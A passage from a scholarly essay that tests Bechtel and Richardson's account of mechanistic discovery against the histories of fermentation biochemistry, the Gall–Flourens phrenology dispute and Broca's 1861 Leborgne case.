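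Buchner regarded zymase as a single enzyme for about eight years, then helped show that it contained several. The encyclopedia entry *History of Biology* credits that finding only to "others". Buchner's proposed pathway wrongly included a lactic acid step, but it was already a small linear chain.

The problem with the book's account is more one of emphasis than of error. The order is right, at least for Eduard Buchner, who named zymase, but the outline leaves out how tentative the first theory was and that critics were proposing several enzymes almost from the start.

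### What the vitalists wanted explained

Whether the 1897 experiment was the defeat of vitalism that popular accounts often describe depends on which vitalists one means. In his Nobel lecture, *Cell-Free Fermentation*, Buchner used "vitalistic" for the view that fermentation results from the life activity of micro-organisms, which someone could hold without believing in a special vital force.

Pasteur is the best example. He had shown that yeast grew or stayed alive whenever fermentation took place, and concluded that the two always go together. When asked for the chemical cause, he replied that he was completely ignorant of it. He also considered whether yeast might make a substance like pepsin, the digestive enzyme, which acts on the sugar. He wrote of this and a rival suggestion, "I neither admit them nor reject them". Buchner's juice refuted Pasteur's rule that there is no fermentation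 without life, but it did not refute a theory of what life contributes, because Pasteur had declined to offer one.

Harden took part in the research he describes, and in places he writes Whig history, ranking Liebig, Pasteur and Traube by how near each came to discovering zymase and putting Traube first. His report of the arguments after 1897 is more valuable. Several critics suggested that the yeast juice contained living fragments of protoplasm. They pointed out that it lost its power to ferment within days and that many antiseptics affected it much as they affected living yeast.

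Buchner and his colleagues had good evidence that the active material in yeast juice was not alive. They could precipitate it with alcohol and ether, dry it to a powder, and still ferment sugar with it. They could also dry yeast and heat it for six hours at 100°C, after which it no longer grew but still fermented. Harden concluded that anyone who called such material alive would need a new conception of life.

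These experiments did not answer a different objection from Neumeister and Wroblewski, who thought that the cell's many enzymes were joined in complex structures. An active juice shows that fermentation can happen without an intact cell, but not how the enzymes are arranged inside one. Bechtel says that Buchner and others believed they had just overthrown the protoplasm theory, and that they rejected Neumeister and Wroblewski's view because its supporters tied it to that theory.

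Bechtel goes further and suggests that the biochemists of the 1930s rediscovered the perspective of these older biologists, since they too found that the cell is an organized system. He means only the older biologists' general outlook, not their theories. Even that is generous, because the two groups described different kinds of organization, and the later discovery did not vindicate the earlier idea. The protoplasm theorists had in mind a physical structure, whereas the biochemists found a circulation of phosphate among dissolved molecules. They worked out much of it in extracts that no longer had the cell's structure.

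### A linear chain with loops in it

If the three stages followed one another neatly, phosphate and coenzymes should enter the story after the linear chain. They came before it.

Harden and his colleague William Young were investigating why fermentation in yeast juice slows after a few minutes. By 1906 they had established that zymase needs a coenzyme, which survives boiling and passes through a membrane that holds back larger molecules. Buchner's side was not convinced at first, and its paper *Existiert ein Coenzym für die Zymase?* ("Does a coenzyme for zymase exist?") pointed out that a little potash could also roughly double the juice's early fermenting power.

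Harden and Young also added phosphate to the juice. Fermentation sped up for a while and then fell back to its old rate, and the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the phosphate they had added. Most of that phosphate ended up attached to sugar, in a compound called hexosediphosphate (sugar diphosphate below). In 1908 they proposed two reactions to explain this:

1. 2 sugar + 2 phosphate → 2 alcohol + 2 carbon dioxide + sugar diphosphate + 2 water
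2. sugar diphosphate + 2 water → sugar + 2 phosphate

One sugar molecule takes up the phosphate, which makes the other break down. The slow second reaction then releases the phosphate for another round. Overall, the two reactions turn one molecule of sugar into two of alcohol and two of carbon dioxide.

Harden's 1914 book describes the "remarkable cycle of changes" that phosphate goes through in this scheme, along with the coenzyme and a special enzyme that releases the phosphate. Harden was much less confident about the intermediate substances between sugar and alcohol. He thought sugar probably breaks down in stages, but there was still much doubt about what they were. So in 1914 a leading researcher knew more about the parts of the later integrated system than about the linear pathway that was supposed to precede it.

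In the same year, Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed the pathway that most researchers accepted, which left out phosphate. In it, sugar splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal, a three-carbon compound, which is converted to pyruvic acid, then acetaldehyde, then alcohol. This pathway comes closest to the book's linear model, but it has a loop. When acetaldehyde is reduced to alcohol, another molecule of methylglyoxal is oxidized to pyruvic acid, which yields the next molecule of acetaldehyde. Bechtel himself points out the loop and says it was there for a purely chemical reason, because every oxidation has to be balanced by a reduction.

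Some of the contrast between "linear" and "integrated" also comes from how people draw the reactions. In *Organization and Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel observes that biochemists usually picture fermentation as a stream from glucose to alcohol with other reactions off to the side, but that these side reactions often form cycles connecting different points in the stream. He cites the fermentation chapter of *Discovering Complexity* for this.

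Phosphate dropped out of the accepted pathway for nearly twenty years because researchers assumed that any intermediate in fermentation must ferment as fast as sugar. This rule is sound for a simple chain, where all the sugar has to pass through every intermediate, so no intermediate can ferment more slowly than the sugar does. Sugar diphosphate fermented very slowly in yeast juice, so Harden and Young excluded it. Krebs used much the same reasoning when he set citric acid aside in 1936.

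They were wrong. Bechtel attributes the slowness to the loss of important enzymes when the juice was made. The rule also fails when one step depends on what another step supplies. In the pathway as biochemists now understand it, early reactions take phosphate from a carrier molecule and later reactions put phosphate back on it, so adding an intermediate on its own leaves out something that the earlier reactions would have supplied.

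Methylglyoxal failed the same test, since living cells could not ferment it at all. But researchers excused this failure by arguing that adding a substance from outside is not the same as having the cell produce it. They could have said the same of sugar diphosphate. The test did not decide between the two schemes by itself, and an account in which biochemists simply followed the evidence from simpler to more complex models would leave this out.

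The sequence is partly right, since before the 1930s there was no accepted pathway in which phosphate carried energy from one reaction to another. But researchers found some of the connections between reactions before they had a complete linear model, and for a time they preferred a scheme without them.

### Phosphate returns by way of muscle

Until about 1920 most researchers treated fermentation in yeast and the formation of lactic acid in muscle as separate problems, though we now know that the reactions are nearly identical. Muscle also does measurable work and gives off measurable heat, so muscle researchers had to explain these as well as the chemical intermediates.

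Gustav Embden repeated Buchner's work with juice pressed from muscle. The juice formed lactic acid, but adding glucose did not make it form more. He knew that working muscle releases phosphoric acid, and he found that his juice produced lactic acid and phosphoric acid in equal numbers of molecules, which suggested that both came from one precursor. In 1914 he added Harden and Young's sugar diphosphate, and the yield of lactic acid went up. Most of the phosphate that working muscle releases comes from other compounds, so Embden was right about the pathway partly because he misread where that phosphate came from.

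In 1933 Embden and his colleagues proposed a new scheme that replaced Neuberg and Kerb's intermediates with versions that carry phosphate. In this scheme, sugar diphosphate splits into two three-carbon phosphates. One of these is oxidized to phosphoglyceric acid, which leads to pyruvic and then lactic acid. Embden's group had little new experimental support for the scheme. Other researchers had already isolated the important compounds, and one of those researchers had dismissed phosphoglyceric acid as a by-product.

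Otto Meyerhof approached the problem by studying the heat that muscle gives off. Contracting muscle gave off more heat than the formation of lactic acid could account for, and recovering muscle gave off less than burning all the lactic acid would produce. Meyerhof proposed that the muscle rebuilds about three quarters of the lactic acid into glycogen, its stored carbohydrate, using energy from burning the rest. He had published this cycle by 1924, though he didn't know how the burning and the rebuilding were connected. The cycle explained the recovery heat but not the extra heat of contraction.

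In the late 1920s other researchers discovered two compounds in muscle, phosphocreatine and adenosine triphosphate (ATP), that release a great deal of heat when they lose phosphate. Meyerhof and Karl Lohmann suggested phosphocreatine as the source of the missing heat, then withdrew the suggestion because they could not see what would rebuild the compound. Einar Lundsgaard made the decisive observation while studying the metabolism of amino acids. He found that muscles poisoned with iodoacetate could still contract without forming any lactic acid, while their phosphocreatine broke down, so lactic acid could not be the immediate source of the energy.

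Meyerhof and Lohmann linked these reactions in 1932. The breakdown of ATP supplies the energy to rebuild phosphocreatine, and the formation of lactic acid supplies the energy to rebuild ATP. Embden's scheme then simplified their account, because his intermediates already carried phosphate that could pass directly to the carrier. By 1939 biochemists had worked out the last essential reaction.

Bechtel argues that researchers who divided the cell's activity into separate enzyme reactions supplied most of the facts, but that Embden and Meyerhof saw how the reactions fitted together because they built speculative models of the whole process and asked what it did for the muscle. Neither approach would have been enough alone. On this account, the linear model had its own difficulties, but it gave way when chemists who worked on muscle brought in measurements of heat and work that the yeast chemists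 had not needed to explain.

### Is feedback the problem?

The most direct challenge to the book's treatment of biochemistry is White's (2016) doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Decomposing complexity*, which Bechtel co-supervised. White asks when biochemists are justified in studying the parts of a pathway separately and using the results to explain how the whole pathway behaves over time. Bechtel and Richardson take biochemists to assume that pathways are nearly decomposable, with weak interactions between the parts. White argues that near decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity for pathways, and that Bechtel and Richardson overstate the trouble that feedback and nonlinearity cause.

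White's alternative, "causal law modularity", requires that the causal laws governing each part stay the same when the part is taken out of the pathway. Suppose, for example, that one enzyme makes a product at a rate of 12/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the amount of product present, so the product slows its own production. A second enzyme removes the product at a rate of 2*c*. The amount settles where the two rates are equal, at *c* = 2, whereas without feedback it would settle at 6. The feedback has a large effect, but someone who had measured each enzyme separately could still work out the result.

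If the first enzyme attaches to a neighbouring protein inside the cell and works twice as fast, at 24/(1 + *c*), the amount settles at 3 and the prediction of 2 is wrong. The feedback is the same as before, but the first enzyme now follows a different law.

White agrees with Bechtel and Richardson that the strategy is risky, but disagrees about why. He thinks the laws governing parts of pathways depend heavily on context, so the strategy may often be unwarranted. He also leaves open whether there is emergent behaviour, which would require a pathway to show at least one causal law that its isolated parts do not.

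If White is right, the assumption that Bechtel and Richardson attribute to biochemists has to change, but no date or event in the history of fermentation does. White's charge is therefore the same kind as the complaint about Lakatos's Prout, although White mainly asks whether the strategy is justified rather than what particular chemists believed.

The fermentation episode gives White some support. Researchers arguing over sugar diphosphate and methylglyoxal asked whether a substance behaves the same way when added from outside as when the cell makes it, not how strongly the reactions interacted. Their question is close to White's. Biochemists also worked out the phosphate system largely by taking it apart, using extracts and poisons such as fluoride and iodoacetate to block one reaction at a time. If integration alone made decomposition fail, this should not have worked as well as it did.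 But none of these chemists wrote about modularity in either sense, so this is evidence about what their arguments required, not what they consciously assumed.

### Where the candidate parts came from

An investigator using decomposition knows to look for component reactions, but not which ones to try. In *Discovery of causal mechanisms*, Scholl and Nickelsen (2014) look for an answer in two later episodes from biochemistry. One is Peter Mitchell's 1961 proposal about oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells use energy from oxidizing food to make ATP. Mitchell suggested that oxidation drives hydrogen ions across a membrane and that their return powers ATP production. The other is the work of Melvin Calvin and Andrew Benson, who between 1946 and 1954 traced the reactions by which plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar.

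Scholl and Nickelsen find that these investigators transferred causal knowledge from one problem to another, recombined pieces of it, and reversed known processes. Photosynthesis illustrates such a reversal, because plants run part of Embden's pathway backwards when they turn phosphoglyceric acid into three-carbon phosphates and join two of those to make sugar diphosphate.

The fermentation researchers took similar steps. Neuberg and Kerb's predecessors took their first candidate intermediates from chemists' experiments breaking down sugar with alkalis. Embden transferred Buchner's method from yeast to muscle. His 1933 scheme is almost literally a recombination, since it joins Neuberg and Kerb's chain to Harden and Young's phosphate.

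Bechtel and Richardson never claimed that their two heuristics were the only ones, but these other moves limit how much of the history those heuristics can explain. Scholl and Nickelsen argue that philosophers writing about the discovery of mechanisms have paid too little attention to how scientists combine existing knowledge to define the range of possible solutions and then search it. They also deny that a method must either work on any subject or belong to a single field. Embden needed both a general strategy and knowledge of the phosphate esters to recombine them with the yeast chain.

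## What was the dispute over phrenology about?

Bechtel and Richardson used Gall as a case of direct localization and Flourens as a case of "The Rejection of Mechanism". Bechtel later co-wrote an essay on Gall's legacy that gives a mechanist account of the dispute between Gall and Flourens.

According to the essay, Gall was right that the mind has distinct capacities and that these depend on distinct parts of the brain. But he also thought that the skull fits closely over the brain and that a stronger capacity needs a larger organ. He therefore looked for people with a striking talent or deficit and matched it to a bump or hollow on the head. He arrived at 27 faculties, including verbal memory, destructiveness and physical love, and made a simple localization for each by giving it its own organ. Later researchers kept the idea of localization but studied brain damage and electrical stimulation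 instead of skulls.

The essay lists Flourens among the opponents of mechanism, as a dualist who denied that knowledge of the brain could help explain the mind. It compares such opponents to the vitalists, who were often right about the faults of crude mechanisms but had little positive method of their own.

Robert Young's history of brain localization gives a different picture of both men.

### Gall's search for faculties

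As a boy, Gall noticed that schoolmates who memorized things easily had large, prominent eyes. He saw the same thing at university, and reasoned that if memory had an outward sign, other talents might have one too. When he studied medicine, his teachers taught him a lot about the functions of the muscles and internal organs but nothing about what the parts of the brain do, and he began to suspect that heads differ in shape because brains do.

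Young is most interested in how Gall chose his faculties. Earlier writers had taken theirs from philosophy. For example, the physiologist Georg Prochaska wrote in 1784 that different parts of the brain probably served understanding, will, imagination and memory. Gall objected that everybody has these faculties, so they can't explain why one person is musical and another is good with machines, or why one species differs from another. He pointed out that all bodies have weight and extension, but knowing this doesn't help a naturalist tell gold from copper. He looked for better categories in schools, jails, asylums and biographies of famous people, and by comparing humans with animals.

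So it is a little unfair to say only that Gall picked the wrong faculties. He was trying to base a decomposition of the mind on observation, which Young thinks nobody had done before. Several of his categories are also research topics again, including maternal behaviour, verbal memory and numerical ability. Young gives this little weight, because the terms have changed meaning so much that a full list would be "an elaborate pun".

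He also criticizes Gall's method. Gall could always find another example in favour of a faculty, but he had no way of showing that one of his correlations was false. Gall's explanations were circular too. When he said that a woman loves her children because she has a large organ for the love of offspring, he explained no more than the doctor in Molière's play who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a soporific tendency.

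A mechanist can accept all of this. In *Decomposing the brain* (2002), Bechtel replies to the psychologist William Uttal, who had attacked brain imaging in *The New Phrenology*. Bechtel argues that neuroscience is likely to reach its goals by proposing decompositions that are probably too simple and incorrect, and then revising them. On this view, Gall's 27 faculties are the kind of first attempt one should expect. However, this defence works only if evidence can force a revision, and Gall's method did not allow that. The revisions came from people who used other methods and often started from other faculties.

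Gall also settled most of his doctrine before he studied brains, and he assigned his organs to places on the skull before he identified them with parts of the brain. He was developing the doctrine by 1792, lectured on it by 1796 and first published it in 1798. Yet Johann Spurzheim, who became his pupil in 1800, reported that Gall had not begun to examine the structure of the brain by then. The historian and the mechanists agree on this. The essay on Gall's legacy quotes him as saying that anatomy had served only to confirm what he had found about function.

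Bynum (1976), in *Varieties of cartesian experience in early nineteenth century neurophysiology*, traces Gall's confidence that the organs existed partly to a belief he shared with the surgeon Benjamin Brodie, that the universe is designed and so structure and function fit each other perfectly in every living thing. Young quotes a passage that supports this, in which Gall argued that nature has built a separate apparatus for every other function and that the brain should be no exception. If Bynum is right, Gall learned from observation which organs there were, but he was already partly convinced that there were some, which is hard to square with the picture of him as an observer. Bechtel and Richardson give a somewhat different reason for localizing, which is that it makes a hard problem manageable.

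### Flourens was a localizer too

Young finds it ironic that Flourens, not Gall, first showed by experiment that different parts of the brain have different functions. Earlier experimenters had mostly pricked, pinched or compressed the brain, and often could not say which part they had injured. Flourens exposed one part at a time and removed all of it if he could. He chose young animals with soft bones, minimized bleeding, and waited for the shock and swelling to pass before drawing conclusions. Luigi Rolando had reported removing parts of the brain as early as 1809, but Young credits Flourens with first using the method successfully, on the cerebellum at the back of the brain.

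Flourens summarized the results in a polemic against Gall, first published in 1842:

| Part removed | What the animal loses |
|---|---|
| Cerebellum | Regulated locomotion |
| Quadrigeminal tubercles (small swellings in the midbrain) | Sight |
| Medulla oblongata (where the brain joins the spinal cord) | Breathing, and so its life |
| Cerebral hemispheres | Understanding, and nothing else |

Flourens wrote in *Phrenology Examined*, the English translation of his book, that the brain as a whole is a "multiple organ" made up of four organs. He even criticized Gall for failing to tell these organs apart and for spreading the mental faculties over the whole brain.

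Flourens used ablation for both decomposition and localization. He also divided voluntary movement into component functions. In his account, the hemispheres will the movement, the cerebellum coordinates it, the spinal cord and medulla combine the muscle contractions, and the nerves excite them. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, this is closer to complex localization than anything in Gall, whose organs mostly worked side by side. But as Young points out, Flourens supposed that no nerves connected the hemispheres with the lower centres, which left unexplained how the will reached the muscles.

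In a later paper, *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, Bechtel acknowledges that Flourens distinguished the functions of the brain stem, cerebellum and cerebrum. On this account, Flourens disagreed with Gall about the cerebrum, where Flourens found no separate regions for perception, memory or problem solving. This is a good reply, because Gall cared about mental faculties and Flourens did refuse to divide them. But it means that Flourens rejected the decomposition of one organ, which is much less than "the rejection of mechanism".

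The essay on Gall's legacy is harder to defend. Opponents of mechanism may have generally lacked a positive method, but Flourens is a bad example. Young thinks Flourens's methods did more for the science than his findings, and one of them, ablation, is still in use. Flourens also praised Gall for demonstrating that the brain is the mind's only organ. He argued that the understanding is a unit because an animal that loses one faculty loses them all. The argument may be poor, but it shows that he thought studying the brain could teach us about the mind.

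Flourens also saw the problem with simple localization. Gall had given every intellectual faculty its own perception, memory, judgement and imagination. Flourens complained that this made each faculty a complete understanding in itself. Elsewhere in the book he says that a faculty is only a name for the fact that needs explaining. A mechanist would make much the same complaint, since assigning a whole task to one organ doesn't explain how the organ performs it.

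### What slicing the hemispheres could show

Flourens gradually sliced away the hemispheres to find out whether they had separate parts. He reported that he could take a considerable slice from the front, back, top or side without destroying an animal's intelligence. As he removed more, the intelligence weakened and finally disappeared, and all the faculties were lost together.

Gall replied that Flourens "mutilates all the organs at once", so that a million such experiments would prove nothing. If the hemispheres consisted of ten organs standing side by side like books on a shelf, cutting an inch off the top of the row would damage all ten, and the animal would get a little worse at everything. The same would happen if the hemispheres were a single undivided organ, so the result doesn't favor either theory.

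But a cut from the front, back or side of the brain should destroy only one or two of Gall's organs, and Flourens says he made such cuts too. Gall's objection is therefore incomplete without a reason why Flourens would have overlooked the loss of a single faculty. The way Flourens tested his animals provides one.

Flourens removed both cerebral lobes from a hen and kept her alive for months by feeding her himself. Several times he starved her for up to three days and then held food under her beak, but she did not eat. When he put sand in her beak, she swallowed it as she would grain. He concluded that animals without their lobes have no perception, and hence no memory, judgement or will. Young calls the method half-experimental. Flourens carefully controlled what he removed, but he had no standard test of what an animal could still do. Edward Thorndike introduced such tests for animals in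 1898. A hen that had lost one of Gall's faculties and kept the others could easily have looked normal.

Flourens also worked mainly with birds, in which the area of cortex that controls movement is small or absent. This is partly why he decided that the hemispheres do not directly excite movement. When Rolando made a pig's muscles contract by stimulating its hemispheres, Flourens answered that the current must have spread to the structures below.

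Some of Flourens's observations have held up better. W. W. Norton's textbook account, *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology*, says Gall's objection to the slicing was at least partly right, but it credits Flourens with noticing that animals sometimes recovered even though the lost tissue did not grow back, particularly if they were young and had lost little of it. Treating Flourens only as an obstacle to localization overlooks this finding.

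Young believes that philosophy determined how Flourens interpreted his results. Flourens dedicated *Phrenology Examined* to the memory of Descartes and quoted his claim that the body can always be divided but the mind cannot. On this view, if the mind is a unit, its organ must also act as a unit. Flourens thought that dividing the mind led to materialism and left no room for free will.

This is convincing evidence about what Flourens thought in 1842. But he had presented his first experiments twenty years earlier, and Young himself says that Flourens became increasingly concerned with philosophy after 1842. In the 1824 edition of his main work, Flourens is inconsistent about whether the hemispheres have any part in sensation, while in the 1842 edition he consistently says they do not. It is quite possible that he believed in the unity of the mind all along and read it into his results. But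 the experiments may also have come first, and he may have found support in Descartes only later. Historians, like philosophers, can explain someone's earlier work by reasons he only stated afterwards.

Historians also disagree about why Flourens did the experiments. Cornel (2017), in *Something Old, Something New, Something Pseudo, Something True*, writes that he devoted them to disproving organology. Young traces them to Albrecht von Haller, the eighteenth-century physiologist who had tried to establish which parts of the body contract when touched and which produce sensations. Young's explanation is more likely, because Flourens began with peripheral nerves and the spinal cord, whereas Gall's organs were supposed to be in the brain. Cornel's remark comes in a short background overview, and her main subject is the later history of the word "phrenology".

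### Patronage in Paris, politics in Edinburgh

In the mechanist version, researchers gave up Gall's doctrine because its assumptions were faulty and other people ran better experiments. The careers of the two men suggest there were other reasons too.

Emperor Francis I banned Gall's lectures in Vienna in 1802 on the grounds that they led to materialism. Gall eventually moved to Paris, where he and Spurzheim submitted a memoir to the Institute in 1808. The commission that reviewed it was equivocal about their anatomy and refused to consider their account of what the brain does. Flourens arrived with a letter of introduction to Georges Cuvier, the leading figure in French science, and the commission that reviewed his first memoirs was enthusiastic. Cuvier and two colleagues sat on both commissions. Young thinks Flourens's work was well received largely because of Cuvier's support, though he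 adds that Flourens deserved his honours. Flourens had both the better patron and the better experiments, so we can't separate their effects on how his work was received.

In Edinburgh the dispute was more public. The anatomist John Gordon attacked phrenology in the *Edinburgh Review* in June 1815, and his article at first convinced a young lawyer named George Combe. La Vie des idées recounts that Combe later went to a dinner party where Spurzheim dissected a human brain. Combe said he was fully persuaded of phrenology only after making his own observations. In *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society*, Kaufman and Blomfield (2002) attribute his conversion to the public debates between Spurzheim and Gordon in 1816. Combe, his brother Andrew and some others founded the Edinburgh Phrenological Society in 1820.

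Shapin (1975), in *Phrenological Knowledge and the Social Structure of Early Nineteenth-Century Edinburgh*, uses this conflict as a case study in the sociology of knowledge. He argues that the social context, and what the ideas did for people in it, can explain the course the conflict took. He explicitly defends this approach against histories that treat knowledge as autonomous. His account departs further from the mechanist version than Young's does. Young thinks Flourens misread his evidence, but the evidence still matters a great deal in Young's account.

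Historians did disagree with each other about this case. Shapin was responding to Geoffrey Cantor's account of the debate, and Cantor replied in the same journal with *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate* (1975). The reply accepts many aspects of Shapin's history but objects to others, and rejects Shapin's claim to have explained the debate in social terms.

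The essay *Hamilton on Phrenology* disputes Shapin's explanation of why the philosopher William Hamilton denounced phrenology in the late 1820s. Shapin had argued that Hamilton's attacks were a symptom of class conflict, but the essay concludes that he made them to advance his career. Hamilton, a Whig, had lost the university's chair of moral philosophy to a Tory in 1820, and in 1836 he beat Combe and others to the chair of logic. These dates fit the essay's conclusion, but they don't show what Hamilton was thinking. Ambition for a university post is also a social motive, so if the essay is right, Shapin chose the wrong social explanation for Hamilton, which is a milder criticism than Cantor's.

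Bechtel and Richardson can reply that they openly set social circumstances aside. That is reasonable if they claim only that investigators use localization as a heuristic, but it becomes a problem if they also claim that evidence alone decided between Gall and his opponents. But Shapin could be completely right about Edinburgh without telling us much about Flourens, who operated on pigeons in Paris for an audience of academicians. Combe and his society were promoting a popular movement, and people can take up or resist a movement for reasons that have little to do with how discoveries are made.

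### Organology, phrenology and "new phrenology"

Historians now often separate that movement from Gall's own doctrine. According to Cornel, Spurzheim changed little in organology, but each new version had less anatomy and more missionary zeal. Combe wanted to use phrenology to reform education and criminal justice, and in the United States Orson Fowler and his family made money from it. John van Wyhe's history of phrenology, which Cornel cites, also discusses Gall and Spurzheim separately.

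Roger Cooter, another historian of the movement, distrusted the word "pseudoscience". He argued in 1982 that privileged groups had long used it to protect their authority, and that the British establishment did so when young phrenologists challenged the social order. Cornel agrees that the label is anachronistic for Gall, whose work was respectable in its day. She finds it slightly more appropriate for the popular phrenologists, whom many contemporaries already regarded as quacks.

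The distinction corrects only a detail in the essay on Gall's legacy. The essay says that Spurzheim supplied the word "phrenology" in 1818, but Cornel's bibliography includes an 1815 article by Thomas Forster with the word in its title. The mechanist argument doesn't depend on the date. If anything, the distinction helps the mechanists, who want to keep Gall's idea of localization and discard the quackery. But they can't blame all the faults on his followers. Gall himself felt heads for bumps, and in Young's view his increasingly uncritical reliance on them was "the undoing" of his scientific work.

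Gall's reputation as a founder of localization theory has held up fairly well. The idea that different areas of the cortex have different functions had been around since the mid-1700s, but *The birth of localization theory* maintains that it had no impact until Gall made it central to his thinking. The chapter credits Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig with showing that localization was valid. In 1870 they made a dog's muscles contract by applying current to particular points on its cortex.

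Cornel doubts that the history was this straightforward. She searched for the phrase "new phrenology" in texts from 1840 to 2017 and found that scientists had used it both to praise and to insult. Combe used it in the 1840s for what he considered poor copies of Gall's system. Around 1900 it was most often a compliment, and meant experimental research on localization that could guide brain surgeons. Since the 1980s it has nearly always been an insult, usually aimed at brain imaging, and critics seldom explain what they mean by it. The evidence for the early period is thinner, since only about 6 per cent of her more than 1,200 Google Scholar results date from before the 1980s. Her French searches also found surprisingly little, perhaps because the databases favour English.

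Her best evidence is an exchange in the journal *Science* in 1912. The psychologist Shepherd Franz attacked localization as a "new phrenology", and the physiologist Frank Pike defended it. But Franz accepted that some sensory and motor functions have definite places in the brain, and objected only to assigning complex mental processes to specific places. Pike believed that localized areas work together, not as independent organs, and admitted that he wasn't sure where Franz stood. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star, whose work Cornel builds on, had found the same kind of overlap between the two sides in Britain, and attributed the localizers' victory partly to their having more money and institutional power.

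Bechtel explains their success differently. He says that after Broca, Fritsch and Hitzig, and Hermann Munk's work on vision, rejecting all localization in the cortex was no longer plausible. This is compatible with much of what Star says. The experiments ruled out the extreme view that the cortex has no specialized areas, but Franz didn't hold that view. They gave much less reason to choose between moderate positions like his and Pike's, so money and institutions could have influenced that choice.

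Flourens would fit into this later debate better than into the one about mechanism. Like Franz, he localized the simpler functions and refused to divide the complex ones, although he drew the line much lower, at the hemispheres. Cornel shows that the two labels fit Franz and Pike poorly, yet she classes Flourens with the opponents of localization and doesn't mention the functions he localized. A philosopher revising the chapter on Flourens would find that Cornel and Young describe him differently.

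## What did Broca's case of 1861 establish at the time?

Bechtel describes Paul Broca's work in one sentence, in the chapter where he acknowledges what Flourens localized. He writes that in 1861 Broca localized articulate speech in a region of the left prefrontal cortex, because patients with damage there had speech deficits. This comes first in his list of successes, followed by those of Fritsch and Hitzig and of Munk. Together, he writes, they "seemed to answer" Flourens's doubts about dividing up the cerebrum.

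Bechtel's account is so short that a reader could easily conclude that Broca's colleagues gave up Flourens's theory after he showed them a damaged brain in 1861, though Bechtel doesn't say this. In *Re-examining Paul Broca's initial presentation of M. Leborgne*, Lorch (2011) followed the proceedings of the Paris Society of Anthropology from January to June 1861 to check what happened. She wrote for the 150th anniversary of the case and does not discuss Bechtel, whose chapter came out a year later.

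Broca was the society's secretary, so he wrote the record. Lorch warns that Broca may have slanted it, as another historian thinks he did when he reported a debate about microscopes in the 1850s. But if he had wanted to promote his own case, he would have exaggerated his colleagues' interest in it, so his record is fairly good evidence that they showed little interest.

### Six months of meetings

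Broca had helped found the society in 1859. In early 1861 its members talked mostly about race, heredity and skulls. On 21 February Louis Pierre Gratiolet, an anatomist who had mapped and named the convolutions (folds) of the cortex, discussed an unusually large skull from Mexico. He argued that brain size has nothing to do with intelligence. Broca, who believed the two were related in both individuals and racial groups, spoke against him.

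Ernest Auburtin, a physician who had just joined, then accused Gratiolet of defending Flourens's view that the cortex works as a unit. Auburtin said that strokes in the frontal lobes abolish language without affecting sensation or movement, while damage further back can paralyse a patient and leave the intellect intact. He described a patient of his who had lost all speech and whose autopsy showed bleeding only in the frontal lobes. He got the idea from his father-in-law, Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, who had defended it since 1825 and had taught Broca.

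On 7 March the members heard about a patient of Eugène Dally, a young physician applying to join. The man was 33, partly paralysed on his right side, and had few words left, although his intelligence seemed intact. In the end he could say only his name and birthplace. Dally thought such cases were fairly common, and the meeting then moved on to Peru and Bolivia.

Two weeks later Broca answered Gratiolet with his own skull measurements. Near the end of his talk he turned to Auburtin's subject. He admired Gall's anatomy but rejected his map of the faculties. He held that the brain's five lobes were distinct organs with distinct functions, and left open whether the same was true of single convolutions. So Broca already accepted some localization four weeks before he presented his famous case.

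Auburtin returned to the subject on 4 April with more published cases and a model of speech. He distinguished the organs that pronounce words, the part of the brain that coordinates their movements, and the connection between the two. In this model, disease could damage the organs or the coordinating part separately. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, Auburtin had decomposed speech and assigned its component functions to different parts. The record contains no response from the other speakers that day.

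A week later, staff at the Bicêtre hospital moved a man named Leborgne, who had gangrene in his right leg, to Broca's surgical ward. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, he was the son of a teacher and had entered the hospital at 30, after losing his speech. He had been there for 21 years. People called him Tan because he answered nearly every question with that syllable.

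In a longer paper published that August, Broca wrote that he had proceeded as if Bouillaud's theory were true because he thought this was the best way to test it. Auburtin had promised to abandon the theory if anyone showed him a well-described case of this kind without damage to the frontal lobes. Broca therefore asked him to examine Leborgne and predict where the damage had started. Auburtin said it must have started in one of the frontal lobes. Leborgne died on 17 April. Broca did the autopsy the next day and took the brain to the society a few hours later.

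In *Loss of Speech, Chronic Softening and Partial Destruction*, the short published report of that meeting, Broca described the case as quite similar to some of Auburtin's and concluded that damage to the frontal lobe had caused the loss of speech. Gratiolet spoke next and returned to the volume and form of the brain. He mentioned in passing that Auburtin placed language in the frontal lobes, and rejected this in favour of Flourens's theory and a belief in the soul. According to Lorch, he did not mention the case Broca had just presented. Besides Broca's minutes, historians have a 40-page pamphlet of the talk published under Gratiolet's own name, *Observations sur le poids et la forme du cerveau*, though it may simply reprint the society's text.

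On 2 May Broca reminded the members of Leborgne. He called it a bizarre coincidence that the patient had come to him during the discussion, and said he had not meant to take sides. By June Gratiolet was talking about skull measurements again, and the members argued about brain size all summer. Nobody gave another paper on where language is located in the brain. Stephen Jay Gould, who retold this debate in 1981, did not mention Leborgne.

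Lorch concludes that the case was a minor diversion. It clearly was for the society, but probably not for Broca, who announced on 18 April that he would deposit the brain in a museum and publish a full report. Lorch herself takes this as a sign that he thought the case important. She is less convincing when she suggests that he gave the library an old paper on the spinal cord on 2 May to calm the argument, since people give papers to libraries for many reasons.

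### From a lobe to a convolution

In April Broca placed the oldest damage in the middle of the left frontal lobe but did not single out a convolution. He claimed much more in his August paper for the Anatomical Society.

Broca first asked what Leborgne had lost. He defined the general faculty of language as the ability to connect ideas with signs of any kind. Leborgne still had this, since he understood most of what people said and answered with gestures. He could also move his tongue freely, and his voice was normal. But he could not coordinate the movements that make words. Broca called this loss *aphemia*. He was unsure whether patients with aphemia had forgotten how to articulate, like a child who understands speech but can't yet talk, or had a disorder of fine movement, but he thought forgetting was more likely.

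According to Broca, the greatest obstacle to research on localization was poor analysis of functions, and good analysis "must necessarily precede" the search for their organs. He was already recommending decomposition followed by localization, which supports Bechtel and Richardson's account of how scientists reason better than a story of instant success would.

Broca also said in advance what further cases could show:

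- If damage to any convolution in any lobe could cause aphemia, then articulate speech has no particular place in the brain, and other faculties of the same order probably don't either.
- If the damage is always in the same convolution, then that convolution is the seat of articulate speech, and localization by convolution is established.
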